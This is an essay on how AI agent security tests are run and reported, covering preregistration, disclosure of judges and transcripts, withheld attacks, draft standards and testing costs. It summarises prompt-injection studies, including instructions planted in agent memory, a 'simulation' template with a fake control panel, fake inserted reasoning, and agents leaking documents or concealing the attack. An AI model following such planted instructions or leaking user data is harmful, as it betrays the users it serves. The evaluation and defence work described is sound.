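Machine-learning researchers held preregistration workshops in 2020 and 2021 at NeurIPS, one of their main conferences, according to the references in *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* (2023). Several studies from 2026 suggest what happens when people write plans before testing models and agents.

The largest registered study in agent security is Leong's *Injection-Execution Dissociation* (2026). He registered 115 comparisons of defences against malicious instructions stored in an agent's memory, then carried out 5,040 runs on nine models. Seven comparisons dropped out because the attack never succeeded even without a defence. Registration could not prevent software faults elsewhere in the project. A bug in the memory tool had lowered the attack success rates in other experiments, and Leong had to replace those results. An earlier screen of 21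 models was also misleading, because the malicious document was not in the collection that the agents searched.

Researchers often depart from their plans. *IatroBench* (2026), which tests whether models leave out important medical information, planned detailed scoring for all 3,600 responses in its main run but completed it for only 245. It also skipped a registered check of the scoring method. The paper lists the registered tests beside the ones actually run, so readers can see the differences and discount the results accordingly. *Written Instructions Versus Searched Prompts* (2026) was stricter. Its plan for one experiment said any recorded deviation would make every claim "descriptive only", and after one deviation the paper drew no verdict from that experiment.

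A registered judge can also be wrong. In *Where Agent Defenses Fail* (2026), the registered judge found five cases in which an agent leaked information in encoded form, and later decoding found three more. The paper reports both counts, which is better than keeping a known error or quietly replacing the planned result.

Registering a plan also doesn't make up for a small sample. *RuntimeTickets* (2026) fixed its setup and analysis before comparing defences on matched pairs of test cases. Unauthorised messages got out in 45.5% of pairs under a list of allowed actions and in none under the new defence. These percentages are consistent with a sample of 11 pairs. If there were 11, the defences differed in only five pairs, and a sign test gives p = 0.06.

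### Discoveries nobody planned

Registration suits researchers who already know what they want to test, but much security research is a search for something unexpected. Rehberger, for example, had to think of his attack on auto mode before he could have registered it. *Reproducibility in Machine Learning for Health* similarly calls ordinary preregistration impractical for developing models because the work is exploratory.

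Vaccaro replies that researchers can publish such findings if they label them exploratory, and confirm them later in a registered test if necessary. A claim that one agent is more secure than another needs a registered test, because a tester can get that result by choosing among many comparisons, but a working attack hardly needs one, since a vendor can reproduce it.

Exploratory work sometimes matters more than the planned result. In one of Leong's experiments, GPT-5.4 never leaked a document in 40 runs, but the user had asked only for a draft email and the model almost never sent one. In a follow-up that Leong labels exploratory, the user asked the model to send the email, and it leaked the document in all 20 runs. *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough* (2026) had a plan for testing a detector of planted instructions. The detector scored 0.998, where 1 is perfect. Checks added afterwards showed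 that simple metadata such as prompt length could score 1.000 on some of the attacks, so the detector may not have been recognising attacks at all. The paper lists every check its researchers tried after seeing the score, including those they discarded.

Horton and colleagues doubt the benefit of preregistration "when it costs $1 and 30 seconds to run an experiment". Vaccaro replies that cheap experiments make it easier to search for a desired result. In her simulation of 2,430 versions of one experiment on model bias, the measured effect ranged from strongly positive to strongly negative. The objection is even weaker for held-out attacks, because readers cannot rerun the test without the attacks.

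A study can include both planned and exploratory work. Karamchandani and colleagues saved and hashed their altered test cases before seeing how the models responded. The first results on tool names led them to ask whether a name's length and format mattered as well as its meaning. They added a comparison to test this, fixed its analysis before running it, and described it in the paper as a follow-up prompted by the earlier results.

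## What a report should disclose and what it may withhold

A registered plan is useful only if readers can compare it with what the tester did. Readers also need to check for errors that no plan would prevent, most of which they cannot detect from a published attack success rate. The table lists the details that would reveal these errors.

| Disclosure | Error it can expose |
|---|---|
| Full configuration of each agent, with version and test dates | An outdated or weakened rival, or a result that no longer applies |
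| Runs and successes for each scenario | A gap that comes from a handful of scenarios |
| The judge's rules, prompts and error rates | Successes or failures that the judge got wrong |
| Excluded scenarios and runs, with reasons | Removal of inconvenient results |
| Transcripts | Attacks that never reached the agent, or software faults that looked like resistance |
| Attack budget, and the systems the attackers practised on | More effort against one product than the other |
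| Who paid, and who could stop publication | Results published only because they suited the sponsor |
| Who chose the competitor's settings | A rival tested in a form that its users would not run |
| The competitor's response | Mistakes that only the competitor would notice |

Transcripts are the most useful item to disclose because a reader can recalculate several of the others from them. A transcript records what the agent read, wrote and did during a run. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists such records among the core components of any agent system and recommends logs that reveal tampering, with personal information removed where necessary.

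Publishing an agent's full configuration is harder than it sounds, because the official system prompt may be only a small part of it. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 in November, it published a 31,881-character system prompt. According to *Claude新旗舰刚发，95万字绝密提示词被扒光了* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, a hacker known as Pliny within hours posted what he presented as the complete version from Claude Code, which ran to 953,659 characters. If the leak is genuine, the official text was about 3% of the whole, and roughly 330,000 of the remaining characters defined the agent's 128 tools. Tool definitions matter for security because even a tool's name can change how often attacks succeed.

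A report can leave out the text of a million-character prompt, but it needs a version identifier that refers to one exact text. The developer has to keep that text so that an auditor can ask for it later. The leaked prompt for Fable 5, five months earlier, had only about 120,000 characters, so a model name alone is little help in identifying what the tester attacked.

### Who paid, and who set up the rival

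Anthropic disclosed that it commissioned the August 2026 comparison, but it did not say in its post whether Trajectory Labs could have published the results if Codex had done better. The right to publish matters more than the payment, because tests need funding and a sponsor that cannot block publication has much less influence over what readers see.

The Arena paper describes its backers in more detail. Dziemian and colleagues report that the UK AI Security Institute and several AI developers sponsored the contest, and that Gray Swan ran it and wrote the paper. Anthropic proposed the contest and made suggestions about its design. OpenAI, Amazon and Meta also helped with the scenarios. Of the nine companies whose models took part, three (Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta) have employees among the authors. Google does not, and its Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest attack success rate, while Anthropic's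 Opus 4.5 had the lowest. Participants saw the models under random false names, so they could hardly have favoured a sponsor. A company that helps to write the scenarios could still gain an advantage by knowing what kinds of task to expect. Nothing in the results suggests that this happened, but readers can consider the possibility only because the paper discloses each company's role.

Security companies also have a stake in the results. PromptArmor, which works on the risks of buying AI products, publishes a leaderboard of 22 models. On its *FrontierBreach* page, it advertises "leading" attack success rates against every provider's frontier models, and it benefits from alarming figures. Gray Swan's interests are more mixed because it ranks developers' models and also makes an automated attacker that Anthropic has used in its own evaluations. Anthropic then cited Mythos 5's record low score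 on a Gray Swan benchmark in the model's system card. A report should disclose such ongoing business between tester and developer, even if the developer did not pay for the test being reported.

The choice of the competitor's settings can matter as much as the funding. Testers have handled it in several ways, none of them neutral:

- PromptArmor ran every model at "medium" reasoning effort. The label is the same, but companies decide for themselves how much reasoning "medium" means.
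- Dziemian and colleagues switched off extended reasoning for ten of their 13 models, so that models without it would not be at a disadvantage. They also asked vendors to turn off security filters that normally run by default. When they later replayed successful attacks on Kimi K2, 35% worked without reasoning and 30% with it, so the setting probably affects security.
- In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, figures for other developers' models generally come from those developers' publications or from public leaderboards. Each developer then chooses its own settings, but the tests may not match.

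The fairest method is probably to test every product twice, once with the settings its developer recommends and once with the same settings for all products. If the ranking is the same both times, the choice of settings is unlikely to explain it.

A competitor could also catch mistakes if the tester showed it the configuration and results before publication. Anthropic's August post contains no response from OpenAI and does not mention a request for one. If asked before publication, OpenAI could have requested a rerun on its newer Auto-review or pointed out a bad setting. The competitor should have a short deadline to reply and no veto, so that it can't suppress a bad result by not answering.

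### Why developers withhold things

Developers have good reasons to keep some of this material private, and the best one is that other people can use published attacks. Dziemian and colleagues found one attack template that succeeded in 21 of their 41 scenarios and against nine models with only small changes of wording. It tells the agent that it is inside a simulation and gives it a fake control panel. The researchers described the template in general terms but withheld the exact text because anyone could have pasted it into an email.

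The argument for withholding attacks is even stronger when they target a competitor's product. If Anthropic had published the attacks that beat Codex in August, readers could have checked the result, but criminals could also have used them against OpenAI's customers. Anthropic was right to withhold them. It did not state in the post whether OpenAI, which would have had the most use for the attacks, received them.

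Publishing attacks also lets developers train on them. But Nasr and colleagues found that a filter is easier to beat when its developer explains exactly how it works. Keeping such details secret may not work for long. Pliny's version of the Fable 5.2 prompt appeared just over two hours after the model's release.

Transcripts raise a different problem because they can contain other people's data. Anthropic analyzed harm in real coding sessions using only accounts that had opted in to data use for training and analysis, but those users did not agree to have their source code published. The problem is much smaller for a test in a simulated inbox, where the tester invented all the emails.

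These reasons justify withholding the text of attacks, the internal rules of defences and the private data of users. They don't justify withholding the number of successes in scenario 17, the number of runs the tester excluded, the judge's error rate, the hours the attackers spent or the name of the sponsor. An attacker learns almost nothing from this information, so a developer needs a reason other than security to withhold it.

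### Checking attacks that stay secret

Several remedies let outsiders check at least part of a secret test. The Arena's organisers used three of them.

They published 95 attacks that had succeeded against Qwen3 VL, an open-weight model from Alibaba that anyone can download. None of these attacks had transferred to a closed model, meaning one that runs only through its owner's service. They also published all the software needed to run the scenarios but withheld the other attacks. A reader can use this material to examine the scenarios, run the judge and confirm that the attacks work on Qwen.

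Readers cannot use the published attacks to check the ranking. These attacks make up less than 4% of the 2,679 in the organisers' benchmark, and the organisers chose them because they fail on closed models. If a vendor replayed them on a new closed model and reported a success rate near zero, that would be almost no evidence that the model is secure.

The 95 attacks could also do some harm. They worked on Qwen, and Alibaba cannot update copies that people have already downloaded. Some may occasionally work on the closed models too, because the researchers ran each attack only once per model, and an attack that works one time in ten on a particular model would fail a single test 90% of the time. Running each candidate ten or twenty times before release would reduce this risk. The added danger is still small, because attackers with an open model on their own machines can develop attacks this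 weak themselves.

The organisers gave the complete data to the UK and US institutes and offer to test other people's models on the full benchmark. Giving trusted auditors access is the only remedy that lets someone check the actual result while the attacks are still dangerous, but everyone else has to trust the auditor. Both institutes commented on the scoring and the scenarios and have employees among the authors, and the UK institute was also a sponsor. They are competent to check the data but are not outsiders. An auditor should have had no part in the test and should publish a statement of what it checked, for example "we reviewed 200 verdicts and disagreed with six".

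Developers that took part received the successful attacks on their own models, along with those on open-weight models. This lets them fix weaknesses quickly, but it could also distort later comparisons. A company that received hundreds of working attacks can train against them, which may make its model look better in the next contest than the model of a company that didn't take part. A published comparison should therefore list the attack data that each developer had already received from the same tester.

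The Arena paper also summarises attacks by type. The researchers had language models label the tactics in each submission and group the labels into nearly 1,000 clusters, then reduced these to 27 strategies. The most successful strategy, inserting fake reasoning that the agent might mistake for its own, worked 4.3% of the time. Publishing such summaries carries little risk and helps defenders prepare for these kinds of attack. Readers can also see whether a single trick produced most of the successes. However, they cannot check the judge's verdict on any particular run, and the rates depend on how a language model sorted the attacks.

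The remaining option is delayed release, in which testers publish everything once the developers have had time to respond, as security researchers often do with software flaws. Timing is harder with models. A software flaw usually affects one product and can be fixed with a patch, but the attacks that beat Opus 4.5 often worked on the other models in the contest too, so a release timed to suit one developer could expose the customers of a dozen others. The products compared may also be obsolete by the time the attacks are safe to publish. Late publication does little for someone choosing between them today, but it lets readers judge whether the tester's earlier work was reliable, and expecting that scrutiny gives testers a reason to be careful.

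These remedies work best together. A tester can immediately publish the results for each scenario and a summary by attack type, give the attacks to an independent auditor, and set a date for reviewing whether to release them. The report should also list what the tester withheld and why. Anthropic did something similar outside security testing when it published a redacted version of its *Risk Report* (2026), an assessment of catastrophic risks from its models, with a section on the scope of the redactions.

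### Five recent reports

The table covers a commissioned comparison, two system cards, a contest and a vendor's leaderboard, all from 2026.

| Report | Who ran the test | What it states | What it omits, or what limits a check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code and Codex, August (Anthropic) | Trajectory Labs, for Anthropic | Versions, permission modes, reasoning effort, numbers of scenarios and runs, and the model the attacks originally targeted | The judge, results per scenario, transcripts, attack budget, legitimate tasks completed, any reply from OpenAI |
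| Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 system card, September (Anthropic) | Mostly Anthropic, with some outside tests | Which of the two configurations faced each test, and where rivals' figures generally come from | Rivals' figures mostly come from other publications, so the settings may differ |
| Opus 5.5 system card, September (Anthropic) | Anthropic | That agent tests ran without the extra safeguards used in production, and that one kind of resistance got worse | The claim of equal or better resistance covers the evaluations "we report" |
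| Arena paper (Dziemian and colleagues) | Gray Swan, with 464 participants | Judging rules, the excluded first round, attempts and successes, and each organisation's role | Nearly all the attack text, and results with vendors' filters on |
| FrontierBreach leaderboard (PromptArmor) | PromptArmor | Reasoning effort, 95% intervals, and the source of the tasks and attacks | The leaderboard gives percentages without counts, and its note does not define "k=5" |

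The Arena paper is the easiest of the five to check, although it withholds most of its attacks. For example, it describes the judge in detail. A program checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action, and a language model scored the agent's reply on up to three criteria, including whether the reply concealed the attack. Each score had to exceed 7 out of 10. The researchers disclose that they based this threshold on their experience of earlier contests and did not tune it on the new data, so a reader who considers 7 too strict can question that choice.

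The FrontierBreach leaderboard does not define "k=5", which leaves the meaning of its success rates unclear. All 22 rates match a whole number of successes out of 210. For example, Gemini 4 Carbon's 2.4% is 5 out of 210, and Grok 4.5's 91.4% is 192. Each model's score therefore almost certainly comes from 210 results. PromptArmor may have run 42 test cases five times each, or it may have made five attempts at each of 210 cases and counted a case as breached if any attempt worked.

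Claude Fable 5.2 scored 10.0%. If PromptArmor ran 42 cases five times each, the attack succeeded in 10.0% of runs. If it made five attempts at each of 210 cases and counted a case as a success when any attempt succeeded, the share of successful runs could be anywhere from 2% to 10%. The published intervals are about the right width for 210 independent results, but they would need to be about 1.7 times as wide for 42 cases with a within-case correlation of 0.5. A one-sentence definition of k would show what the score measures and whether the intervals are wide enough.

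Even so, the leaderboard is a useful check on the August comparison because it uses different attacks. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 33.3% and Claude Opus 5 scored 10.0%, which supports the claim that Sol is easier to hijack, but not the idea that attacks on Opus 5 almost never work.

The Opus 5.5 system card shows how a claim can lose its exceptions when another document repeats it. The summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that Opus 5.5 did as well as Opus 5 or better on every prompt injection evaluation in the card, but that it is more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions. According to Digital Matters' *Claude Opus 5.5 Prompt Injection* (2026), the problem concerns text that users paste in themselves, while resistance to instructions in web pages and tool outputs improved. The safety paragraph near the top of Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026)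 describes the model as "more resistant than Opus 5 to prompt injection", adds that it "still has limits", and refers readers to the card.

Anthropic disclosed the weakness in the system card, which would satisfy a rule that only required disclosure somewhere. But someone who pastes a supplier's email into Claude is far more likely to have read the announcement than the card. A reporting standard should require companies to state the most important exception next to the claim wherever they make it.

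### Comparisons that never appear

None of these disclosures helps if the company never publishes the report. Zvi Mowshowitz, who reviews the documentation of most major models, described a milder problem in *Claude Opus 4.5*. He objected that Google's overview of its tests for Gemini 3 Pro repeatedly named a test without giving the result. Anthropic's 150-page card for Opus 4.5 did the same in several places. He accepted that there could be reasons ("I get it, but damn it"). Readers of those documents at least know that the tests took place, but they can't know about a comparison that a company runs, loses and never mentions.

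Publishing only favourable results can mislead readers even if every report follows all the rules in the disclosure table. Suppose ten vendors each run 20 comparisons with rivals that are exactly as secure as they are. Every comparison uses 300 independent attacks on each product, and the true success rate is always 5%. Of the 200 comparisons, about five will show a significant advantage for the vendor that ran the test and about five for its rival. If vendors publish only their significant wins, the public sees about five reports, each with a gap of at least 3.5 percentage points in favour of its sponsor. A reader who saw all 200 comparisons would correctly conclude that the products are about equally secure.

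Nobody outside the companies knows how often developers withhold comparisons in which a competitor's product did better. Developers do publish some unfavorable results, including the weakness in Opus 5.5 and the 7% of attacks that auto mode still missed after Apollo's tests. But those results compare a product with its own earlier versions or with a perfect score, and publishing them hurts a developer less than reporting that a competitor's product is more secure.

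A report's wording can hint at what it leaves out. In its August post, Anthropic says that auto mode matched or beat manual review "on every measure we tested". This is a stronger claim than the one in the Opus 5.5 card, which covers only every evaluation "we report" and so leaves room for unpublished failures. But readers have no list of the measures Anthropic planned, so they can't check the stronger claim.

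A commitment to publish whatever the outcome would supply that list. Before the test, the vendor would announce the comparison and a publication date, and its contract would let the outside tester publish if the vendor did not. An unfixed weakness could justify delaying the details, but not cancelling publication. Psychology's registered reports work similarly, and they contain far more negative results than ordinary papers.

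The commitment should also define a bad result in advance. Otherwise, a company can publish an unwelcome number and describe it as reassuring. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) made this criticism of Anthropic's biology tests. Mowshowitz agreed with the company that the model had not crossed the next risk threshold, but wanted to know what score would have changed the company's conclusion.

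Developers could reasonably object to a duty to publish every test. Their engineers run attacks to find weaknesses, and they would look less hard if they had to publish everything they found. Some developers might also stop commissioning outside comparisons that they could lose. A narrower rule would avoid most of these problems. Developers could test freely in private, but could cite a comparison with a named rival in public only if they had committed before the test began to publishing the result. A developer could still practise in private until it expected to win, and then commit, but it would have to win again on attacks it had not seen, and a lucky private result would not help it do that.

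## Existing guidance and who could enforce it

Making vendors publish unfavorable comparisons would require one body to write a rule and another to enforce it. Government bodies and researchers have published much advice on testing AI since 2025, but most of it covers what models can do rather than how well they resist attack, and almost all of it is voluntary.

### NIST's draft on benchmarks

NIST AI 800-2 is a draft guide to automated benchmarks, which are tests that software runs and scores. CAISI released it on 30 January 2026 and took comments until 31 March, according to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. Other governments' institutes were still citing the January text in July, and no final version seems to have appeared since.

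NIST's draft recommends confidence intervals or standard errors and warns against claims that go beyond what a benchmark covers (Smith, 2026, *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices*). It also suggests that evaluators consider publishing results for each test item and lists releasing transcripts as an "emerging" practice. Following these recommendations would have answered several questions about the August comparison of Claude Code and Codex, such as how many scenarios the 42 successful runs against Codex came from.

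The draft covers automated benchmarks, which work best on tasks that stay the same over time. Adaptive attacks fall outside its subject because the attacker revises them. The draft focuses on capabilities, although it notes that many of its practices also apply to properties such as robustness.

The initial public draft of NIST AI 800-2 treats the number of runs per task mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. In their *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), researchers at Princeton University argue that repeated runs should be a basic requirement, because a developer can more easily fix an agent that always fails the same tasks than one that fails different tasks each time. They also want reports to include the worst outcomes and the severity of failures. Both requests suit security tests well.

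NIST has since released more drafts instead of finishing this one. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes an August draft that helps organisations design their own tests, which may serve each organisation well but makes results harder to compare. NIST released *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) in November, where SI stands for "super intelligence". The most useful draft for security, also from November, classifies attacks on agents by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge (NIST, 2026). A tester could use its terms to state a threat model, but it does not set reporting rules.

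### The measurement network's document

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science is a group of government institutes that test AI. Its ten members include the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and the European Union. The network completed its first guidance document, *Best Practice*, in July 2026, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The document is for outside evaluators who run existing automated tests.

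Its advice on records is more specific than its advice on publication. Evaluators should record the model version, the provider, the exact version of the test code and all settings, and should state whether the model's safeguards were on. They should also keep full logs of both the model and the judge. The document recommends reporting uncertainty, and its glossary calls preregistration best practice. An evaluator could follow all of this advice and still keep the logs private, publishing only an average with an interval.

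One recommendation is that evaluators adjust prompts or settings on different test items from those used for the final result. This would help with choosing a rival's settings. A tester could tune each agent's settings on practice scenarios and then freeze them. Otherwise, the agent tuned more on the final scenarios would have an unfair advantage.

The document excludes red teaming and agent evaluations, although it says many of its practices apply to agent evaluations. For agents, it refers readers to sources including NIST AI 800-2, a draft that mainly covers capabilities rather than attacks.

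### A security score out of 100

*Security Evaluation Benchmark for AI Agents* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is the only one of these documents that sets out how to test and score an agent's security. It proposes 55 measures in four groups. All four authors work for China Mobile. The document is an internet draft, a working paper submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops technical standards for the internet. Anyone can submit an internet draft, and this one expires on 6 January 2027 unless someone updates it.

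The draft's main strength is its coverage, which includes attacks that plant false memories in an agent for later sessions. Existing tests largely miss these attacks. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) reviewed 116 papers and found no benchmark for attacks that build up across sessions. The draft also recommends adaptive attacks, with search programs that keep generating new ones.

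The scoring is much weaker. Each measure is the share of test cases the agent passes, and a weighted average turns the results into a score out of 100. The scoring rules contain no intervals, and evaluators may change the weights to suit the agent and its use. Suppose two agents receive these scores:

| Group of measures | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Model security | 90 | 70 |
| Interaction security | 60 | 80 |
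| Operational security | 80 | 80 |
| Basic security | 80 | 80 |

If model security counts for 40% and each other group for 20%, A scores 80 and B scores 76. If interaction security counts for 40% instead, A scores 74 and B scores 78. This change reverses the ranking and drops A below the 80 points needed for the "low risk" level. A vendor that picked the weights after the test could therefore choose which of the two ranks higher.

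In the draft's own case study, Han and colleagues tested an agent called OpenClaw with two models, one running locally and the other through an outside service. In a task with a faulty download link, the local model went ahead while the other noticed the error and stopped. The published result is a single score of zero for OpenClaw, which does not show this difference. For planted instructions, OpenClaw scored 66.7. If that score came from two passes in three cases, the exact 95% interval would run from 9% to 99%.

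Han and colleagues recommend publishing the target, environment and limits of a test, so that nobody applies one version's score to a whole product line. They advise caution about releasing complete data and would forbid disclosing newly discovered attack chains directly to the public. These restrictions protect users, but the draft would need an auditor or a hashed record before anyone could check the score.

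### The Agentic Benchmark Checklist

*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu et al., 2025) presents the Agentic Benchmark Checklist. The checklist covers whether an agent can pass a task only by doing it, whether the scoring recognises success correctly, and whether the benchmark's report discloses known faults. One faulty benchmark is τ-bench, a customer service test in which an agent that did nothing passed 38% of the airline tasks. The same agent would get a perfect score in a security test, so the checklist's advice to include such trivial agents is worth copying.

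Zhu and colleagues applied the checklist to CVE-Bench, a test of agents' ability to exploit software flaws, and reduced its overestimate of performance by 33%. Benchmark builders have been slow to adopt such advice. Seventeen months later, Steunebrink's *How to Create a Benchmark* (2026) still described frequent validity flaws and missing statistical tests in widely used agent benchmarks.

| Document | Intervals | Adaptive attacks | Versions | Raw results |
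|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST AI 800-2 draft | Yes, or standard errors | Outside its subject | Covers test settings | Suggests results per item; transcripts an emerging practice |
| Measurement network's *Best Practice* | Yes, or another measure of uncertainty | Excludes red teaming | Model, provider and test code | Keep full logs, with no duty to publish |
| Internet draft | None in the scoring rules | Yes | State the target and environment | Caution about releasing complete data |
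| Agentic Benchmark Checklist | Yes | No | Tools used in the tasks | Open data and test software, with some data held out |

None of the four has a rule about the attack budget, the sponsor's power to block publication or the competitor's right to reply.

### What anti-malware testers agreed

Antivirus vendors have argued over comparative tests for decades, and their industry wrote rules of this kind. The Anti-Malware Testing Standards Organization (AMTSO), whose members include both vendors and testers, adopted a testing protocol in 2018. Testers who follow it announce a public test in advance and publish a plan that covers the method, schedule and funding. Vendors can check how the tester configured their product, dispute results and comment on the test. AMTSO then reports whether the tester followed the protocol, but does not vouch for the results.

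A US dispute between the testing firm NSS Labs and the vendor CrowdStrike shows why vendors wanted these rights. In 2017, NSS published poor results for a CrowdStrike product after CrowdStrike failed to stop publication in court. CrowdStrike objected that the test was incomplete and the product badly configured. When the companies settled in 2019, NSS withdrew the results and accepted that it had tested the product without properly enabling its prevention features. Letting CrowdStrike check the configuration before the test could have prevented the error. But CrowdStrike had also argued that its licence terms prohibited the testing, and a vendor able to enforce such terms could block any test it expected to do badly in.

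NSS thought AMTSO's protocol gave vendors too much control. In 2018 it sued AMTSO, CrowdStrike, Symantec and ESET under competition law, alleging that the vendors had agreed to boycott testers who did not follow the protocol. The defendants denied this, and NSS dropped the suit in late 2019 before any trial. AI developers who jointly refused to work with testers outside an approved scheme could face the same accusation, so a rule on testing would be safer if testers, customers and public bodies controlled it.

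Advance notice also carries more risk for agents than for antivirus software. Antivirus testers can collect malware that appeared after the announcement, while an agent tester may have spent months writing the scenarios. The notice should therefore give the dates and configurations but not the attacks. A tester who also records which version the public was using on the day of the test can check whether the vendor supplied a specially hardened one.

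### Fuzzing research after its guidelines

Fuzzing tools look for flaws in a program by feeding it huge numbers of unusual inputs to make it crash. Researchers compare these tools much as vendors compare agents. Because the inputs are partly random, a single run can favour the worse tool.

*Evaluating Fuzz Testing* (Klees et al., 2018) reviewed 32 fuzzing papers and found problems in every evaluation. Most evaluations did not include several runs of each experiment, and those that did used no statistical test to account for the variation. The paper also published guidelines, which other researchers cited widely.

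Six years later, *SoK: Prudent Evaluation Practices for Fuzzing* (Schloegel et al., 2024) examined 150 fuzzing papers from leading conferences and found that about 63% still had no statistical test. Practice had improved, but most papers still reached these conferences without following advice the field had known for years. The two reviews covered different samples, so comparing them gives only a rough measure of the change and cannot show how much of it the guidelines caused.

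### Who could require better reports

Conferences and journals can reject papers, which gives them direct power over researchers but not over what companies publish on their blogs. Most use that power lightly. NeurIPS requires authors to complete a checklist that asks about error bars, but authors may answer "no" if they give a reason. Reviewers could reasonably be stricter about security comparisons and require results for each scenario, which fit in one small file.

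Large buyers have more influence over vendors and can ask for information that the public can't see. A bank choosing a coding agent could require transcripts under a confidentiality agreement, or send its own tester. Governments are also large buyers. According to NIST, an agreement between CAISI and the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for US agencies, will support AI evaluation during federal procurement. Smaller customers have to accept what vendors publish, unless large buyers insist that vendors make the reports public.

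Evaluators can set conditions before they accept work, including the right to publish and to name the sponsor, but a vendor can then hire a less demanding firm. A government programme is harder to replace because its name is respected. According to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*, anyone who enters a model in AITE, NIST's blind-testing programme, must accept its requirements. However, a developer that expects a bad result can stay out.

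Insurers can charge more or refuse cover when a vendor has poor evidence. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an American start-up, combines a standard for agents with audits and insurance. An insurer that pays for breaches has a strong reason to want products tested with realistic attacks. But it needs to know the expected losses from one product, and may not care whether a rival is safer. Certifiers have a similar limitation, because two products can meet the same minimum and still differ greatly in security. Some certificates do not measure resistance to attack at all. ISO/IEC 42001, for example, covers how an organisation manages AI.

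### Advertising law

Advertising law already applies to comparative claims, even without an industry standard. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) expects companies to have a reasonable basis for a factual claim before they advertise it. If a company says that tests prove its claim, it must have tests that prove it.

In 2025, the FTC applied this rule to Workado, which had advertised a detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate. According to the FTC, independent testing found the detector only 53% accurate on general text, and the developer had trained the underlying model for academic writing. The settlement bars Workado from making such claims without reliable evidence. An agent vendor makes a similar mistake if it measures resistance to one kind of attack and advertises resistance to attacks in general.

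In another case, this one about security, the FTC alleged in December 2024 that IntelliVision lacked adequate evidence for advertising that nobody could trick its facial recognition software with a photo or video. By the same reasoning, a claim to have stopped every prompt injection would need far more evidence than a claim to have stopped 720 particular runs.

Neither case involved a named rival. For comparisons, the Lanham Act lets a competitor sue over false or misleading advertising. If the advertisement relies on tests, the competitor can win by showing that the tests don't support the conclusion. European Union law requires comparative advertising to compare verifiable features objectively. A vendor that keeps all its attacks and results secret would have difficulty meeting that requirement.

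A lawsuit or official investigation can also force a company to hand over internal documents, including unpublished comparisons that its product lost, which few other enforcers could find. However, the process is slow and expensive, and the versions in dispute would probably be obsolete by the end. Courts and regulators also have much less power over a research paper than over an advertisement. A vendor can reduce its legal risk by making narrow claims, which helps readers somewhat even if nobody sues.

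### When a checklist becomes a formality

Critics of checklists argue that people learn to fill them in without changing what they do. A trial at the journal *PLOS ONE* supports them. Hair and colleagues (2019) randomly assigned 1,689 manuscripts on animal research either to the usual process or to one that required a completed reporting checklist. No paper in either group met the checklist in full. Authors in the checklist group were more likely to describe how they housed the animals, but they did no better on the items that guard against bias.

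A study of *Nature* and its sister journals found a better result. These journals made a checklist mandatory in 2013, and their editors monitored compliance. Before the change, none of 203 papers on live animals reported all four main protections against bias: random assignment, blinding, a sample-size calculation and an account of exclusions. Afterwards, about one in six did. Similar papers in other journals hardly changed, so the policy probably helped, although the study was not a randomised trial.

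Enforcement probably explains much of the difference. This fits what happened in clinical trials, where authors complied best with rules that readers could easily check, and in fuzzing, where good advice spread slowly without enforcement.

The wording of a checklist item also matters. An author can answer "yes" to "Did you account for uncertainty?" after using an interval formula that fails for success rates near zero. An instruction to list the successes out of ten for each of 72 scenarios is harder to satisfy with an inadequate answer, because readers can see when a row is missing and recalculate the interval from the rows reported.

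## What rigorous comparison costs and how fast teams need answers

Requiring results for every scenario is reasonable only if vendors can afford the runs. The August 2026 comparison of Claude Code and Codex appears to have covered three Claude models and GPT-5.6 Sol, each in two permission modes, for a total of eight configurations. At 720 runs per configuration, that is 5,760 runs. Anthropic did not publish the cost, but several recent papers report the cost of similar runs.

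### What a run costs

*WebArena-Pro* (Kerboua, Pesaran Zadeh et al., 2026) tested agents on 300 browser tasks. Claude Code with Claude Opus 5.5 cost $386, or $1.29 a run, and Codex with GPT 6.1 Sol cost $166, or $0.55 a run. At those prices, the August comparison's 4,320 Claude Code runs and 1,440 Codex runs would have cost about $6,400. The real bill was probably different, because the August models were older and Sol ran at maximum reasoning effort. In *WebArena-Pro*, judging with a small open model added less than $4 to the cost of each set of 300 coding-agent runs.

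Other tests give a similar range. *PiSAs* (2026), a privacy benchmark for agents that serve several users, cost about $0.24 a run, including judging, across 6,480 runs. In *PersonaCUABench* (2026), agents that operate a computer cost an average of $1.60 a run at list prices, with a range of $0.26 to $3.26 depending on the model. Long tasks cost far more. Coding agents in *Video2World* (2026) had to build interactive simulations from videos, and each attempt by Opus 5 or Fable 5.1 cost about $14. At that price, 5,760 runs would cost about $81,000.

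Testers already skip repeat runs to save money. *OSWorld-Pro* (2026) ran each model once, following the practice of an earlier benchmark whose runs could cost thousands of dollars per model. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) reports that the Holistic Agent Leaderboard spent about $40,000 comparing agents on nine benchmarks, with a single run per configuration.

Machine time is a smaller obstacle, because runs can be done in parallel. In *Scaling Agents for Computer Use* (2025), a run took about 15 minutes on average, but 3,610 runs finished in just under 16 hours. At that rate, the August comparison would take about 25 hours.

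### What attackers and scenarios cost

Automated attackers are cheap to prepare. *Agent Against Agent* (2026), which introduced PIMiner, puts the cost of preparing it at about $20 for someone who already has a Claude Code subscription. Attackers trained by reinforcement learning may need 10,000 queries to the target, which can cost more than $100 for a model such as GPT-5. Testing costs more because the target agent has to run on every attempt. Comparing two configurations on 40 scenarios, with 100 attempts at each, takes 8,000 runs, or about $10,000 at Claude Code's $1.29 per run.

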